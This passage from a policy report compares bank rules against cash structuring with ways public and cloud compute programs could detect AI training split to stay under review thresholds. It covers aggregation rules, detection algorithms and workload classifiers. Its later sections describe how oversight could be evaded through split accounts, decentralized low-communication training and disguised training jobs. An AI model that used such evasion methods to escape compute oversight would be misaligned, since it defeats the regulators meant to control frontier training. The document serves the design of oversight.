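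| Knowledge | What employees know or existing systems can add up | What applicants must declare and the program's records contain |
| Who adds | Each bank, for itself | The program, and a common funder across programs |

### What to count, and for how long

A dollar is worth the same at every bank, but a new graphics processor can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. ACCESS deals with this by setting an exchange rate between credits and each machine. EuroHPC JU's threshold is a plain number of hours, so an applicant can get more computing under the same limit by choosing a faster machine.

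Safety rules usually count operations. A program can estimate these as *C* = 3,600 × *h* × *r* × *u*, where *h* is the number of GPU-hours, *r* is the processor's top speed in operations per second, and *u* is the share of that speed that the work achieves. For 50,000 H100 GPU-hours, with *r* at about 10^15 and *u* at 40%, *C* is about 7 × 10^22 operations.

At the same rate, the AI Act's 10^25 operations would take about 7 million GPU-hours, well above the total ACCESS awarded in its September 2024 round. A program of that size has little use for a safety threshold set for the largest models, so its main reason to combine requests will be fairness. A much lower threshold would cover more projects but still miss some dangerous ones. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models trained with far less compute already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons.

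The rule must also specify whether it counts the compute that people request, receive or use. These amounts differ in Osei's laboratory. The four students can draw 1.6 million credits in total, but because ACCESS releases credits in two halves, they have received 800,000 and may have spent only 300,000. Both of the smaller amounts are well below the panel threshold. Counting only spent credits would delay the review until most of the work was over. A program that wants to review work before it starts should count the full amount that each project can draw, plus any pending request, minus any credits that a PI gives back.

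Egan and Heim note that development may take two to four times as much compute as the training run, because developers keep refining the system. A safety rule that estimates the size of a model has to allow for compute that doesn't go into the finished model, but a fairness rule should count all of it, because failed runs also take up machine time.

A bank's one-day period would be too short for research computing, where a single job can run for weeks. EuroHPC JU's smaller allocations last up to three months, the first NAIRR projects had up to six, and a Maximize award usually lasts 12. If Ohio finishes its half of the model in March and Iowa starts the second half in August, a 12-month period would cover both halves, but a three-month period would not. The 12 months should run backward from each new request. With a fixed calendar year, a laboratory could keep its requests from being combined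 by applying in December and again in January, much as a Canadian customer can make one deposit on each side of the daily cut-off.

If a program adds up everything a research group does over a long period, it will catch honest groups, just as a bank that did this would catch honest shops. A group that uses a steady 150,000 credits a month on unrelated small studies would pass 1.5 million in the 11th month. A compute program can use a long period only if it limits the total to related work, so the test of relatedness matters much more here than it does in a bank.

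The November export rule needs no time period because it measures how fast the chips can work at any one time. This suits a rule about large clusters but would not suit a compute program, because a PI who uses half as many processors for twice as long takes just as much from other researchers.

### Whose requests belong together

If a program counts only the projects that each PI leads, none of the four projects count toward Osei, because a student leads each one. If it also counts projects by co-PI, all four do. That rule combines the requests of students who are training one model together, but also those of students who are writing four unrelated theses. An advisor with ten students would need a panel's approval for almost any request, which would penalize large laboratories for teaching.

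Some people are named on projects because their job is to help others. ACCESS gives allocations to Campus Champions, university staff who help local researchers get started, so that those researchers can try out the machines. The program would learn very little from adding up everything under a Champion's name. A shared name is a reason to ask about two projects, but it should not be enough to combine them, just as a common owner is not enough for a bank to combine two companies' transactions.

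The university is an even worse unit for combining requests. It employs both the chemist and the linguist and is often the formal recipient of their grants, but adding their projects together would make large universities, but not small colleges, wait for panels.

For startups, ownership is more useful. The proposed cloud rule and FinCEN's rules for banks both test for owners with at least 25%, while the November export rule tests for the ultimate parent company. The parent test would connect two subsidiaries of one group, even several layers down. Only the 25% test would connect two separate startups in which the same founder holds 30%. EuroHPC JU could use both tests to decide which applications to examine more closely. However, the 25% test could also link startups that have never worked together, because one venture capital firm may own a quarter of each.

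The Ohio and Iowa groups have no people or owners in common, so a test based on either would not link them. If they are building one model together, only a test of the work itself can combine their requests.

### When two projects count as one

Most things that two projects can share, such as a model, code, data, funding or people, are weak evidence that the projects belong together. Thousands of unrelated projects use the same free software for training neural networks, and ACCESS expects applicants to use well-established community codes where they fit. Popular datasets are just as common. Two projects that share unpublished code or private data are more likely to belong together, but a laboratory may use its own software for every study.

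Funding is easy to check because applicants already name their grants, but it can mislead. A large center grant may pay for a dozen separate studies, while a PI with three grants may use all of them for one model. A shared grant is about as good as a shared co-PI as evidence that two requests belong to the same project.

A shared model is the best evidence that two requests should be combined, provided the rule distinguishes between a model that both projects start from and one that both help to build. If Ohio and Iowa each adapt the same public model, they end with two different models and neither project depends on the other, so combining their requests would make little sense. But if Ohio hands Iowa a half-trained model, Iowa's work can't begin without it, and both groups' compute goes into one result.

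The AI Act's way of counting leads to the same distinction, because it adds up the compute behind each model. It also suggests that if one student uses her project to generate synthetic data and another trains a model on it, the total should include the first student's compute. This should apply only to data made for a particular model. Otherwise, strangers' projects would count toward the total of anyone who publishes a useful dataset.

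Some research computing doesn't involve training a model, so a rule that mentions only models would miss a climate simulation split into four requests. A more general test is whether one project needs unpublished results from another. This test would connect four parts of one simulation if each starts where the last one stopped, but not four runs with different starting conditions, since each run can stand alone. To decide whether to combine those runs, a program would have to judge whether the researchers mean to publish them as a single study, and two reviewers could easily disagree about that.

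The test also works poorly for models that teams train separately and combine later. Ohio and Iowa might each train a complete model and then average the two. Neither group needs anything from the other during training, and when they apply, they may not yet have decided to merge their models. A rule can cover plans that exist at the time of the request, but it can't sensibly apply to compute the groups used before they thought of merging.

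Banks avoid most of these questions by adding up a person's cash without asking what it is for. A compute program can't use a rule this simple, but it has a written description of the work for most requests.

### What the program has to know, and who adds

A bank's duty depends on what it knows because customers don't have to explain their deposits, but a compute program can ask applicants for information. A Maximize PI already has to report all the funding that supports the work, and the program could also require every applicant to list related requests. In the Ohio and Iowa case, this is probably the only practical way to learn about the handover before it happens, because nothing in the program's records connects the two groups. Usage logs might show signs of it later.

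The program should also be responsible for what it could find in its own files. Otherwise it could avoid work by not looking. The proposed cloud rule addresses this problem by treating willful blindness as knowledge. A search for shared investigators would find Osei's name on all four student projects in seconds. A search for similar titles and abstracts would take more effort and produce more false matches, but ACCESS already receives these texts.

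Applicants may not know about a related request, as when another laboratory plans to continue training a student's model without her knowledge. The duty to declare should therefore cover only what applicants know and what they could learn by asking their collaborators.

Each program is the natural body to add up the requests it receives. ACCESS, which takes requests for machines at many universities, is much like a bank with many branches. An applicant who uses several programs is more like a customer with accounts at several banks. For example, a PI could hold ACCESS and NAIRR projects for the same model, and each program would see only part of the compute.

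Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies share information to deal with this problem, but see two obstacles. Antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, and customers expect privacy. They find it encouraging that the US government has said sharing information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also mention private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

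Public programs should find this easier, since they don't compete for paying customers and they publish their awards. ACCESS lists the PI's name and institution and the project's title and abstract for every award, and the NAIRR pilot has done the same. Anyone can compare the two lists, but only after the programs have made their awards. ACCESS keeps pending requests confidential but lets NSF staff see them. Since the NSF funds ACCESS and leads the NAIRR pilot, it could compare requests before either program decides. This check would miss commercial cloud use unless the applicant declared it.

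Egan and Heim's warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold don't suit public compute programs very well. Egan and Heim expect most cloud customers to be far below or far above the threshold, so the warnings would flag only a few unusual cases. Public programs set their thresholds within the range of ordinary users. A cloud customer's total also rises gradually, while a PI's total jumps with each award. Someone who asks for a full Discover project passes 50%, 80% and 100% of 1.5 million credits on the same day. The program could more simply tell each PI, with every award, how many more credits they can request for related work before a panel has to review it.

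### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration, and no program has adopted it. It assumes a program like ACCESS, where a panel reviews requests above 1.5 million credits.

> 1. The program treats related requests as one request. If their total exceeds 1.5 million credits, the applicants must meet the requirements of the tier that fits the total.
> 2. The total includes pending requests, all installments of awards from the past 12 months, and older credits that remain unspent. It excludes credits a PI has returned.
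> 3. Two requests are related if both contribute to training the same model, or if one needs unpublished results from the other. Producing data for a particular model counts as contributing to it. Using the same public model, software or dataset does not make requests related.
> 4. If two requests share an investigator, a grant or an owner of 25% or more, program staff may ask the applicants whether paragraph 3 applies. Staff may not combine requests for these reasons alone.
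> 5. Applicants must list the related requests they know of, or could learn about by asking their collaborators, to any public program. Staff must check the list against the program's records.
> 6. Before combining requests, staff must give the applicants their reasons and ten working days to reply. Applicants may keep using credits they have already received.

Osei's students would get a question under paragraph 4 because she is a co-PI on every project. If they are writing separate theses, a short answer should settle it. If they are training one model, their 1.6 million credits would need an Accelerate proposal and panel review. Ohio and Iowa could adapt the same public model without being questioned. If they planned a handover, both would have to declare it, and their combined 3 million credits would just fit within Accelerate's limit.

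The clause would still let the PI with three grants keep three Discover projects for three separate studies, but if all three served one model, she would need a Maximize award for the 4.5 million credits. ACCESS might reasonably object that experts have already reviewed each grant, but those experts judged whether the science was worth funding and probably did not consider whether one model should get that much of a shared machine.

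A mistake would delay some of these applicants much longer than others. ACCESS accepts Accelerate requests all year and usually decides within two weeks, so students whose projects it wrongly combined would lose a few weeks and have to write a three-page proposal. The PI with three grants could wait eight months for a Maximize award, though paragraph 6 would let her keep using the first half of her credits, 2.25 million, while she waits.

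## How banks detect structuring and what the reports cost

Banks monitor accounts over longer periods to find customers who split cash transactions across several days. They file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when the splitting seems deliberate.

### From an alert to a SAR

Monitoring usually starts with software that adds up each customer's cash transactions over a rolling window, such as the past five business days. A bank that totaled each calendar week separately would miss someone who deposits $9,000 on Friday and $9,000 on Monday, but a rolling window includes both.

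The software raises an alert when cash transactions fit a pattern and time window that the bank has chosen. A simple rule might look for customers whose deposits exceed $10,000 over five business days, with no single day's total above $10,000 and at least two days' totals between $8,000 and $10,000. The same rule for withdrawals would catch Jane's two $9,000 checks. FinCEN (2025), in answers to frequently asked questions about SARs, explained that how much a bank monitors should match its risk, given its products, locations and customers.

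An analyst then reviews the alert and compares the deposits with the customer's history, line of business and anything the tellers noticed. A teller may remember that the customer brought $12,000 to the counter, asked about the form and took $3,000 back. The analyst either closes the alert or recommends a SAR. The bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. It is not allowed to tell the customer that it has filed.

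A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if the transactions total $5,000 or more and it has at least reason to suspect they were designed to evade a reporting requirement. The offense of structuring has no minimum amount. Someone who deposits $4,000 at each of three unrelated banks to avoid a currency transaction report (CTR) is therefore structuring, but none of the banks has to file a SAR.

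### Why closeness to $10,000 is weak evidence

Suppose a hardware shop takes in between $9,000 and $9,800 in cash on most days and deposits it every evening. Every five days it deposits about $47,000 without triggering a CTR, so it sets off the rule above every week. A drug dealer with $47,000 to hide could produce the same record. To tell the shop from the dealer, the analyst needs to know why the deposits are that size. An honest shop's deposits should rise and fall with its sales, so some should exceed $10,000 in the weeks before Christmas. If none do, the analyst has a better reason for suspicion than the amounts alone.

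Honest customers also greatly outnumber those who structure, so even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alarms. Let *b* be the share of customers who structure, *d* the share of those the rule catches, and *f* the share of honest customers it flags. The share of alerts that are correct is then *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table uses hypothetical rates. Its first row assumes 100,000 customers who handle cash, 0.5% of whom structure, and a rule that catches 80% of the structurers and wrongly flags 3% of the other customers. Each later row changes one number.

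| Case | Structurers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 400 | 2,985 | 12% |
| The rule catches every structurer | 500 | 2,985 | 14% |
| The rule flags only 1% of honest customers | 400 | 995 | 29% |
| Structuring is twice as common | 800 | 2,970 | 21% |

At the starting rates, about seven of every eight alerts concern an honest customer. Flagging fewer honest customers lowers that share a lot, while catching more structurers barely changes it. Analysts' review also filters out false alerts. If analysts close nine in ten of the false alerts and pass on nine in ten of the correct ones, the bank files about 659 SARs, and 55% of them are correct.

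However, the review takes time, and a bank that closes an alert risks a regulator later disagreeing. If the bank files a needless SAR, its only burden is the work of filing it. Banks therefore have a reason to file when in doubt, and the customer bears part of the burden.

### The October 2025 FAQs

On October 9, 2025, FinCEN issued FAQs jointly with the Federal Reserve and three other federal regulators of banks and credit unions. The agencies said that cash transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report (SAR), and that a bank has to file one only if it has grounds to suspect that the customer meant to evade the separate report required for cash transactions above $10,000.

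According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), banks had come to believe that regulators expected a suspicious activity report (SAR) whenever a customer made several smaller transactions that together exceeded $10,000. Banks often filed SARs on restaurants and other small businesses that had ordinary reasons for their deposits. They also tend to close the accounts of customers who appear in many SARs, so some of these businesses may have lost access to banking. WilmerHale strongly favors FinCEN's clarification but does not say how many businesses were affected.

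Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the FAQs as a way to relieve banks without weakening law enforcement. John Hurley, the Treasury undersecretary responsible for financial intelligence, said that SARs should give investigators useful information and not overwhelm the system with "noise".

The agencies also told banks they could drop some work that no rule required. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people came to read this as a duty to review each customer again after a SAR. The FAQs confirm that banks have no such duty and don't have to document a decision not to file.

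Keeping no notes on closed alerts saves analysts' time, but the bank will then find it harder to work out which of its rules produce the most false alarms.

The FAQs do not change the law, and banks may keep their automated rules. The effect of the FAQs will probably depend on whether examiners stop criticizing banks for closing alerts.

### How many reports banks file, and who reads them

Banks and other financial institutions filed 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*. About 1.25 million of the SARs listed structuring as a suspected activity, often alongside others such as fraud. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) gave a slightly higher figure, 1.316 million. The FAQs can't have caused the fall, because the agencies issued them nine days after the 2025 fiscal year ended.

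Investigators never open most CTRs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, studied the 167 million CTRs filed from fiscal 2014 through 2023. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had accessed 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal. Several agencies also download the reports into their own systems. GAO found that during 2023, agencies accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports through the portal and those systems combined.

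These figures measure use imperfectly. An investigator can download up to 5,000 reports at once without reading them, and each counts as accessed. The portal's search results also show some details of a CTR, and an investigator who reads only those leaves no record. Newer reports have had less time to become relevant to a case, but agencies had accessed only 7.6% of even the 2014 reports by the end of 2023.

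The reports investigators open least often are mostly about ordinary cash businesses. In 2023 they accessed 1.5% of the CTRs that named gas stations and 1.6% of those that named restaurants and bars, compared with 2.3% of all CTRs. These industries are also among those named most often in the reports.

Agencies nonetheless value CTRs. In GAO's survey, to which 60% of the agencies with direct access responded, an estimated 91% considered CTRs important to investigations or prosecutions. But an estimated 90% could have used SARs instead, most with similar efficiency.

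SARs also lead to far more investigations than CTRs do. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) shows that 11.7% of the cases the agency's criminal division opened began with a Bank Secrecy Act report. Of those, 89.3% began with a SAR and 9.2% with a CTR, so only about 1% of the division's cases began with a CTR.

The number of times investigators open CTRs may still understate the rule's effect. Many officials told GAO that criminals know about the $10,000 threshold and change their behavior to avoid it, which makes them easier to detect in other ways. A criminal who splits cash may never appear in a CTR but may cause a bank to file a SAR for structuring. From 2019 through 2022, agencies opened structuring SARs more than 450,000 times a year through the portal alone, although one report can count several times. This detection effect is a good argument for having a threshold,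 but it doesn't show that $10,000 is the right one, since criminals would also have to split larger sums to stay below a $30,000 threshold.

### What the reports cost

FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a currency transaction report takes about eight minutes to file, and GAO used FinCEN's figures to calculate a cost of about $3.40 per report. GAO also interviewed representatives of 13 banks and credit unions. Three thought FinCEN's estimates were reasonable, but others put the cost at between $10 and $81 because staff have to track down missing details and check the forms. At 21.5 million reports a year, the total would be about $73 million at $3.40 each or $1.7 billion at $81 each. The high estimate comes from institutions that would benefit from a lighter rule, and the low one seems to leave out much of the manual review.

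In June 2026, two House Republicans, French Hill and Warren Davidson, wrote to FinCEN that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act costs the financial sector $59 billion a year, according to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee Republicans urge FinCEN to finalize BSA rule* (2026). The letter (House Financial Services Committee, 2026) cites a study that Forrester Consulting did for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, and the figure apparently comes from that study. Even at $81 each, CTRs would account for only about 3% of the $59 billion, so raising their threshold would save a small part of the total.

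Banks can exempt some customers from CTRs, including companies listed on the main stock exchanges and certain other businesses. But large and regional banks told GAO they rarely do so, because an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports. Smaller banks said many of their business customers didn't qualify.

Adding transactions together also costs banks money, because a bank may not know in the morning that someone who brings cash will return in the afternoon. Some banks therefore record the person's details for every transaction, or for any above $500. Three large banks told GAO that they don't collect these details below $10,000. Combined reports can also be hard to use. One bank described CTRs that listed more than 750 people and businesses.

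GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify the aggregation rules, and FinCEN agreed. Court (2026), testifying for the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, went further and asked Congress to end the aggregation requirement. Ending it would save work, but a customer could then avoid a CTR by making two deposits on the same day, and the bank would have to rely on a SAR to report him.

When GAO asked the 13 institutions which alternative would reduce their burden most, seven chose replacing CTRs entirely with SARs, and six chose sending FinCEN data on all cash transactions without a separate report. Under the second option, customers would gain nothing by splitting transactions, since FinCEN would receive data on every amount. But the government would hold records of far more lawful transactions, and most of the privacy groups and think tanks GAO interviewed already object to how much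 personal information CTRs collect.

### A threshold that has not moved since 1972

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972. GAO calculated that this would be about $72,880 in 2023 dollars, and McGuireWoods, counting from 1970, puts it at nearly $80,000 in 2025. A shop that deposited $1,300 a day in 1972 was well below the threshold. If its deposits had only kept up with inflation, they would have reached about $9,500 a day in 2023, enough to set off a structuring alert.

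Inflation therefore makes a fixed threshold stricter every year. Annual CTR filings rose by 62% between fiscal 2002 and 2023, probably in part because of inflation, although better software also helps banks find more transactions to combine. If the threshold had risen with prices, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer CTRs in every year since 2014. A threshold of $20,000 would have cut the 2023 total by 65%. An earlier GAO report cites a FinCEN analysis which found that doubling both thresholds would have reduced 2018 CTR filings by 65%, but SAR filings by only 21%.

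Two bills would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A House committee sent the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2025) to the full House in March 2026. The Senate version, the *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), would keep the Treasury's power to set lower thresholds where the law allows. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade group for small banks, backs both bills. It argues in *Senate panel touts support for bill to raise CTR SAR thresholds* that investigators would get more useful reports and that banks could spend the savings on serving their communities.

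The Treasury can change the CTR threshold without Congress, because it set the threshold by regulation. In 2020 Congress told it to review the amount and report by January 2022, but as of July 2024 it had not done so. The remarks by FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, in July 2026 and by Bessent in September suggest that it may act. However, Roland notes that FinCEN had left higher thresholds out of a related rule proposal. Bessent wants to reduce the burden on community banks, PYMNTS reported. In November FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to lower the recordkeeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

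Law enforcement agencies mostly want to keep the $10,000 threshold, and an estimated 76% of those GAO surveyed thought a higher one would harm their ability to fight crime. In 46% of the investigations the IRS's criminal division opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a CTR below $20,000. The median CTR in its investigations was a little over $12,000, so a higher threshold would remove many of the reports its investigators now find.

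These figures show that a report existed, but not that it helped. People under investigation for tax crimes may often run cash businesses, which generate CTRs whether or not their owners are honest. Some subjects with a CTR below $20,000 probably also had a larger one, which investigators would still find under a higher threshold. To show that the reports helped, the IRS would need to estimate how many cases it would have missed or lost without them, and few agencies track their use of CTRs closely enough to do this.

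The government has lowered the reporting threshold along part of the border with Mexico. Under an order that took effect on September 3, 2026, money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, must file a CTR on cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. The order covers designated ZIP codes in eight counties of Texas and New Mexico and runs until March 1, 2027 (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*).

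The order makes splitting harder. Someone with $9,000 could previously send it in one transaction without a CTR, but would now need ten transactions of $900. But he could also avoid the order by using a bank or driving to a business in another ZIP code. A local, temporary order lets FinCEN collect more reports where it expects smuggling without applying the lower threshold to every shop in the country, although honest people who send money from those ZIP codes still have to give their details.

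### False alarms and thresholds in a compute program

An amount close to a threshold would be even weaker evidence of splitting in a compute program than in a bank. ACCESS invites requests up to each tier's ceiling, so a principal investigator (PI) who asks for exactly 1.5 million credits is probably just asking for the maximum.

Suppose a program has 2,000 projects, of which 20 belong to split requests. If a third of the honest projects are near a ceiling, a rule that flags every project near a ceiling will flag 660 honest ones. Even if it also catches 16 of the 20 split ones, only about 2% of its alerts will be correct. A rule that flags projects with a shared investigator and similar descriptions might flag only 3% of honest projects. If it also caught 16 split ones, about 21% of its 75 or so alerts would be correct. These rates are all invented. Staff could realistically read 75 pairs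 of descriptions, though, and unlike a bank that has filed a SAR, they could tell the applicants what they suspect and ask for an explanation.

The program should also briefly record each alert and its outcome. GAO criticized FinCEN for having no goals or measures specific to CTRs, and a program that doesn't count its false alarms will have the same difficulty deciding which rules to drop. Once staff accept an explanation, the alert should not count against the PI in later reviews. Otherwise, researchers with large laboratories could build up a bad record just by having many projects, much as restaurants could lose bank accounts after repeated SARs.

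Compute thresholds also need updating, but how to adjust them depends on their purpose and unit. A fairness threshold should scale with the program's computing capacity. If a program doubles its capacity and keeps the same ceiling in credits, a request at the ceiling takes half the share it did before, and panels will spend time on requests that now have little effect on other applicants. A program could avoid this by setting each ceiling as a percentage of the credits it expects to award that year.

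A safety threshold set in total operations becomes stricter as computing gets cheaper, much as the $10,000 threshold does with inflation, but faster. If the cost of an operation halved every two years, reaching a fixed threshold would cost one thirty-second as much after ten years, and many ordinary projects might then exceed it. But raising the threshold automatically would be a mistake, because better training methods may let developers build a dangerous model with fewer operations. Someone has to judge which effect is larger. Because the Treasury took so long over its review, the rule should set a deadline for that decision and specify what happens to the threshold if nobody makes it. The bills' five-year interval would be too long for compute, and a yearly review would better match how often programs replace their machines.

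## How split AI workloads could be detected

Applicants who deliberately split a request are unlikely to declare it, so a program that combines related requests also needs a way to find them. Most research on this problem concerns commercial clouds. Seferis and Fist propose a two-algorithm method and argue that it could probably detect compute structuring, largely from records that cloud companies already keep.

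Besides parallel training and disguised workloads, Seferis and Fist consider a developer who trains a model in stages, using a different account or company for each stage. They think this is the simplest and cheapest kind of structuring because the technical work hardly changes.

### What the method assumes

The method depends on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.
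2. These companies can record basic measurements of each job, such as its hardware, duration and network traffic, without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, using customer identifiers in place of names.
5. Developers are in a hurry. Training usually takes about 100 days, and a developer will want to finish within about 18 months.

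The method can succeed by slowing secret training rather than preventing it. Seferis and Fist would be satisfied if it made training take three years or more, since by then the model would be well behind the state of the art.

Cloud companies already do most of the recording and some of the identity checks, but they share little of this information. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure.

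The figure of ten companies covers only those that can host a whole frontier run. A developer who splits the run needs less compute from each company, so smaller companies would have to report too. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Fist co-wrote, suggests that splitting would be difficult if a regulator set its threshold just above today's largest models. The next generation will probably need about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to spread the work over more than ten companies to stay below the threshold, and few companies have enough capacity.

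### Sorting jobs

The first algorithm sorts jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training". If the customer declares that a job is training, the company classifies it as training without further checks. For every other job, the algorithm compares three measurements with thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines (how fast they exchange data). A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training. If it reaches one or two, it counts as potentially training, and if it reaches none, as non-training.

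Suppose a customer says its workload is a weather simulation that needs 3 × 10^24 operations and runs slowly on machines with very fast connections. The workload reaches the thresholds for total operations and bandwidth but not for speed, so the company treats it as possible AI training, even if it really is a weather simulation.

Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations as the threshold for the total. This is a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US order, used here only as an example. The sorting threshold has to be much lower than the reporting threshold because the algorithm is meant to detect pieces of a run.

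A customer who adds fake activity to a job still can't remove the operations that training needs, so a rule based on size is hard to evade. The rule also flags many large jobs that have nothing to do with training. Seferis and Fist accept this because they think missing a dangerous training run is much worse than inspecting a job unnecessarily.

### Adding up one customer's jobs

The second algorithm collects one customer's jobs that might be training. It adds together jobs that run one after another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. It then combines the two groups. If the total number of operations or the average rate reaches a limit in any period, the company flags the customer for inspection.

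The law sets the limit on total operations, while the limit on the rate assumes that developers want to finish quickly. If a run needs *C* operations and the regulator wants it to take at least *t* seconds, the rate limit is *R* = *C*/*t*. Three years is about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, so for 10^26 operations *R* is about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second. An H100 chip can realistically do about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a customer would reach the limit with about 2,600 of them. A developer who wanted to finish the same run in 100 days would need 11 times the limit.

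The rate limit is probably the most useful part of the method because a customer can exceed it on the first day of training, whereas their total passes 10^26 only when the training is nearly finished. Splitting one long job into fifty short ones run in a row also doesn't change the rate.

As written, the algorithm takes only jobs that are running or scheduled. To add up stages that run months apart, the company would also have to keep finished jobs on the list.

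The limits also need regular updating. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After three years, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with about 4 × 10^24 operations, which could be run in six weeks without exceeding the rate limit.

### Heavy users and separate customers

Seferis and Fist argue for their method from assumptions and did not test it on real job logs, so nobody knows how many split runs it would catch or how many honest customers it would flag. They expect false alarms to do little harm, since only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

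However, the rate limit would affect more than a few companies. A customer who rents 3,000 H100s for an hour exceeds it, despite doing less than a twenty-thousandth of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, enough for almost 6,000 customers at the rate limit. The real number must be much smaller, because a few large companies own many of the chips, but a regulator might still have hundreds of customers to inspect.

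The algorithm also adds up sequential jobs without checking whether they are connected. It flags a company that trains ten separate models with 1.5 × 10^25 operations each, just as it flags one that trains a single model in ten stages. A monthly total of cash deposits would have the same fault. The test for simultaneous jobs is better in this respect because it combines jobs only if they exchange data.

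A more serious problem is that the algorithm adds up jobs for only one customer at a time. If the Ohio and Iowa groups train one model together as separate customers, the algorithm never combines their jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a single actor may be coordinating jobs from many different customers. To act on that advice, a regulator would first need another way to link the customers.

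Know-your-customer checks and shared reports could link several accounts that belong to one developer. But because the reports leave out names, every company would have to use the same identifier for the same customer, and someone would have to maintain the list of identifiers. Even a perfect list would not connect the customers in Ohio and Iowa, because they really are different people. To link them, the regulator would have to compare data traffic between all customers, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* says this will probably be difficult unless cloud companies share information.

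### Training that needs little communication

Seferis and Fist identify one case in which their method would fail. When a developer trains copies of a model in several places, the copies normally exchange updates after every step, and each exchange is about as large as the model. In the experiments they cite, researchers reduced this traffic about 500-fold, but with small models and only four servers. They argue that even after a thousandfold reduction, training a frontier model would produce enough regular traffic for a cloud company to notice.

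If the parts could train almost independently, the companies would have hardly any traffic to measure. Developers have trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). However, Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest completed runs of this kind used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models.

### What providers can observe

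Detection depends on what cloud companies can measure. *Governing Through the Cloud* examined this using privacy policies, public sources and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can customers disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Machines requested, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
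| Single machine | How busy the processors and memory are | Some do | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
| Content | Code, data, model settings | Not normally | Unclear |

Providers have two ways to estimate how many operations a customer ran. The simpler is to calculate the number from GPU-hours and the chips' speed, which requires only billing records. The other is to read counters on the chips, which show how much work the chips actually did.

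The billing estimate is less precise, but it gives an upper limit if the provider assumes that the chips ran at full speed. A customer whose chips could have done at most 10^23 operations can't have trained a model that required 10^24. A provider could rule out most customers this way without knowing anything about their work.

### Recognizing a training job

Seferis and Fist's rule sorts jobs only by whether they are large enough to be training. A classifier that could recognize training would reduce false alarms. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliable classification as an unanswered research question, and *Governing Through the Cloud* described earlier classifiers that were right about 95% of the time. It warned that even a 5% error rate could be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

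Newer classifiers do better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier that reads nine basic measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mislabeled 3.06% of the other work as training.

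This works because training takes about three times as much computation as running a finished model on the same amount of data, and so about three times as much energy. A developer can spread out the extra work, but that slows the training.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to deceive the classifier by disguising training. When they spread the disguised training over several chips, the classifier still caught at least 99.6% of it. On single chips, its detection rate ranged from 43% to 87% against the hardest disguises it had not seen before. Their largest machines had eight chips, so the results may not apply to runs on thousands of chips.

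One objection is that Seferis and Fist's defense against structuring fails if customers can hide training from their cloud company. This seems only partly right. A large job would still be flagged for its size, so without a good classifier the method would mainly produce more false alarms. A classifier would matter more for small jobs, which the sorting rule ignores.

Someone who owns the machines could falsify the measurements that Rahman and Tajdari rely on. To avoid this, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, the use of finished models, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. A public computing center has little need for such a probe because it runs its own machines and can trust its own measurements.

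*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training a model may become harder to distinguish from using one. Some training already consists largely of having a model produce practice answers and then learning from the best ones. In one project that Epoch AI describes, producing the answers took four times as much compute as updating the model. A classifier that examined each machine separately might label most of that project as ordinary use. That error would be a problem for a safety rule that counts only training, but not for a fairness rule that counts every GPU-hour.

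### Job logs on a public cluster

Public computing centers already keep much of the data that Seferis and Fist's method needs. Researchers submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that sets when and where each job runs. The scheduler charges each job to a project so that the center can tell when an allocation runs out.

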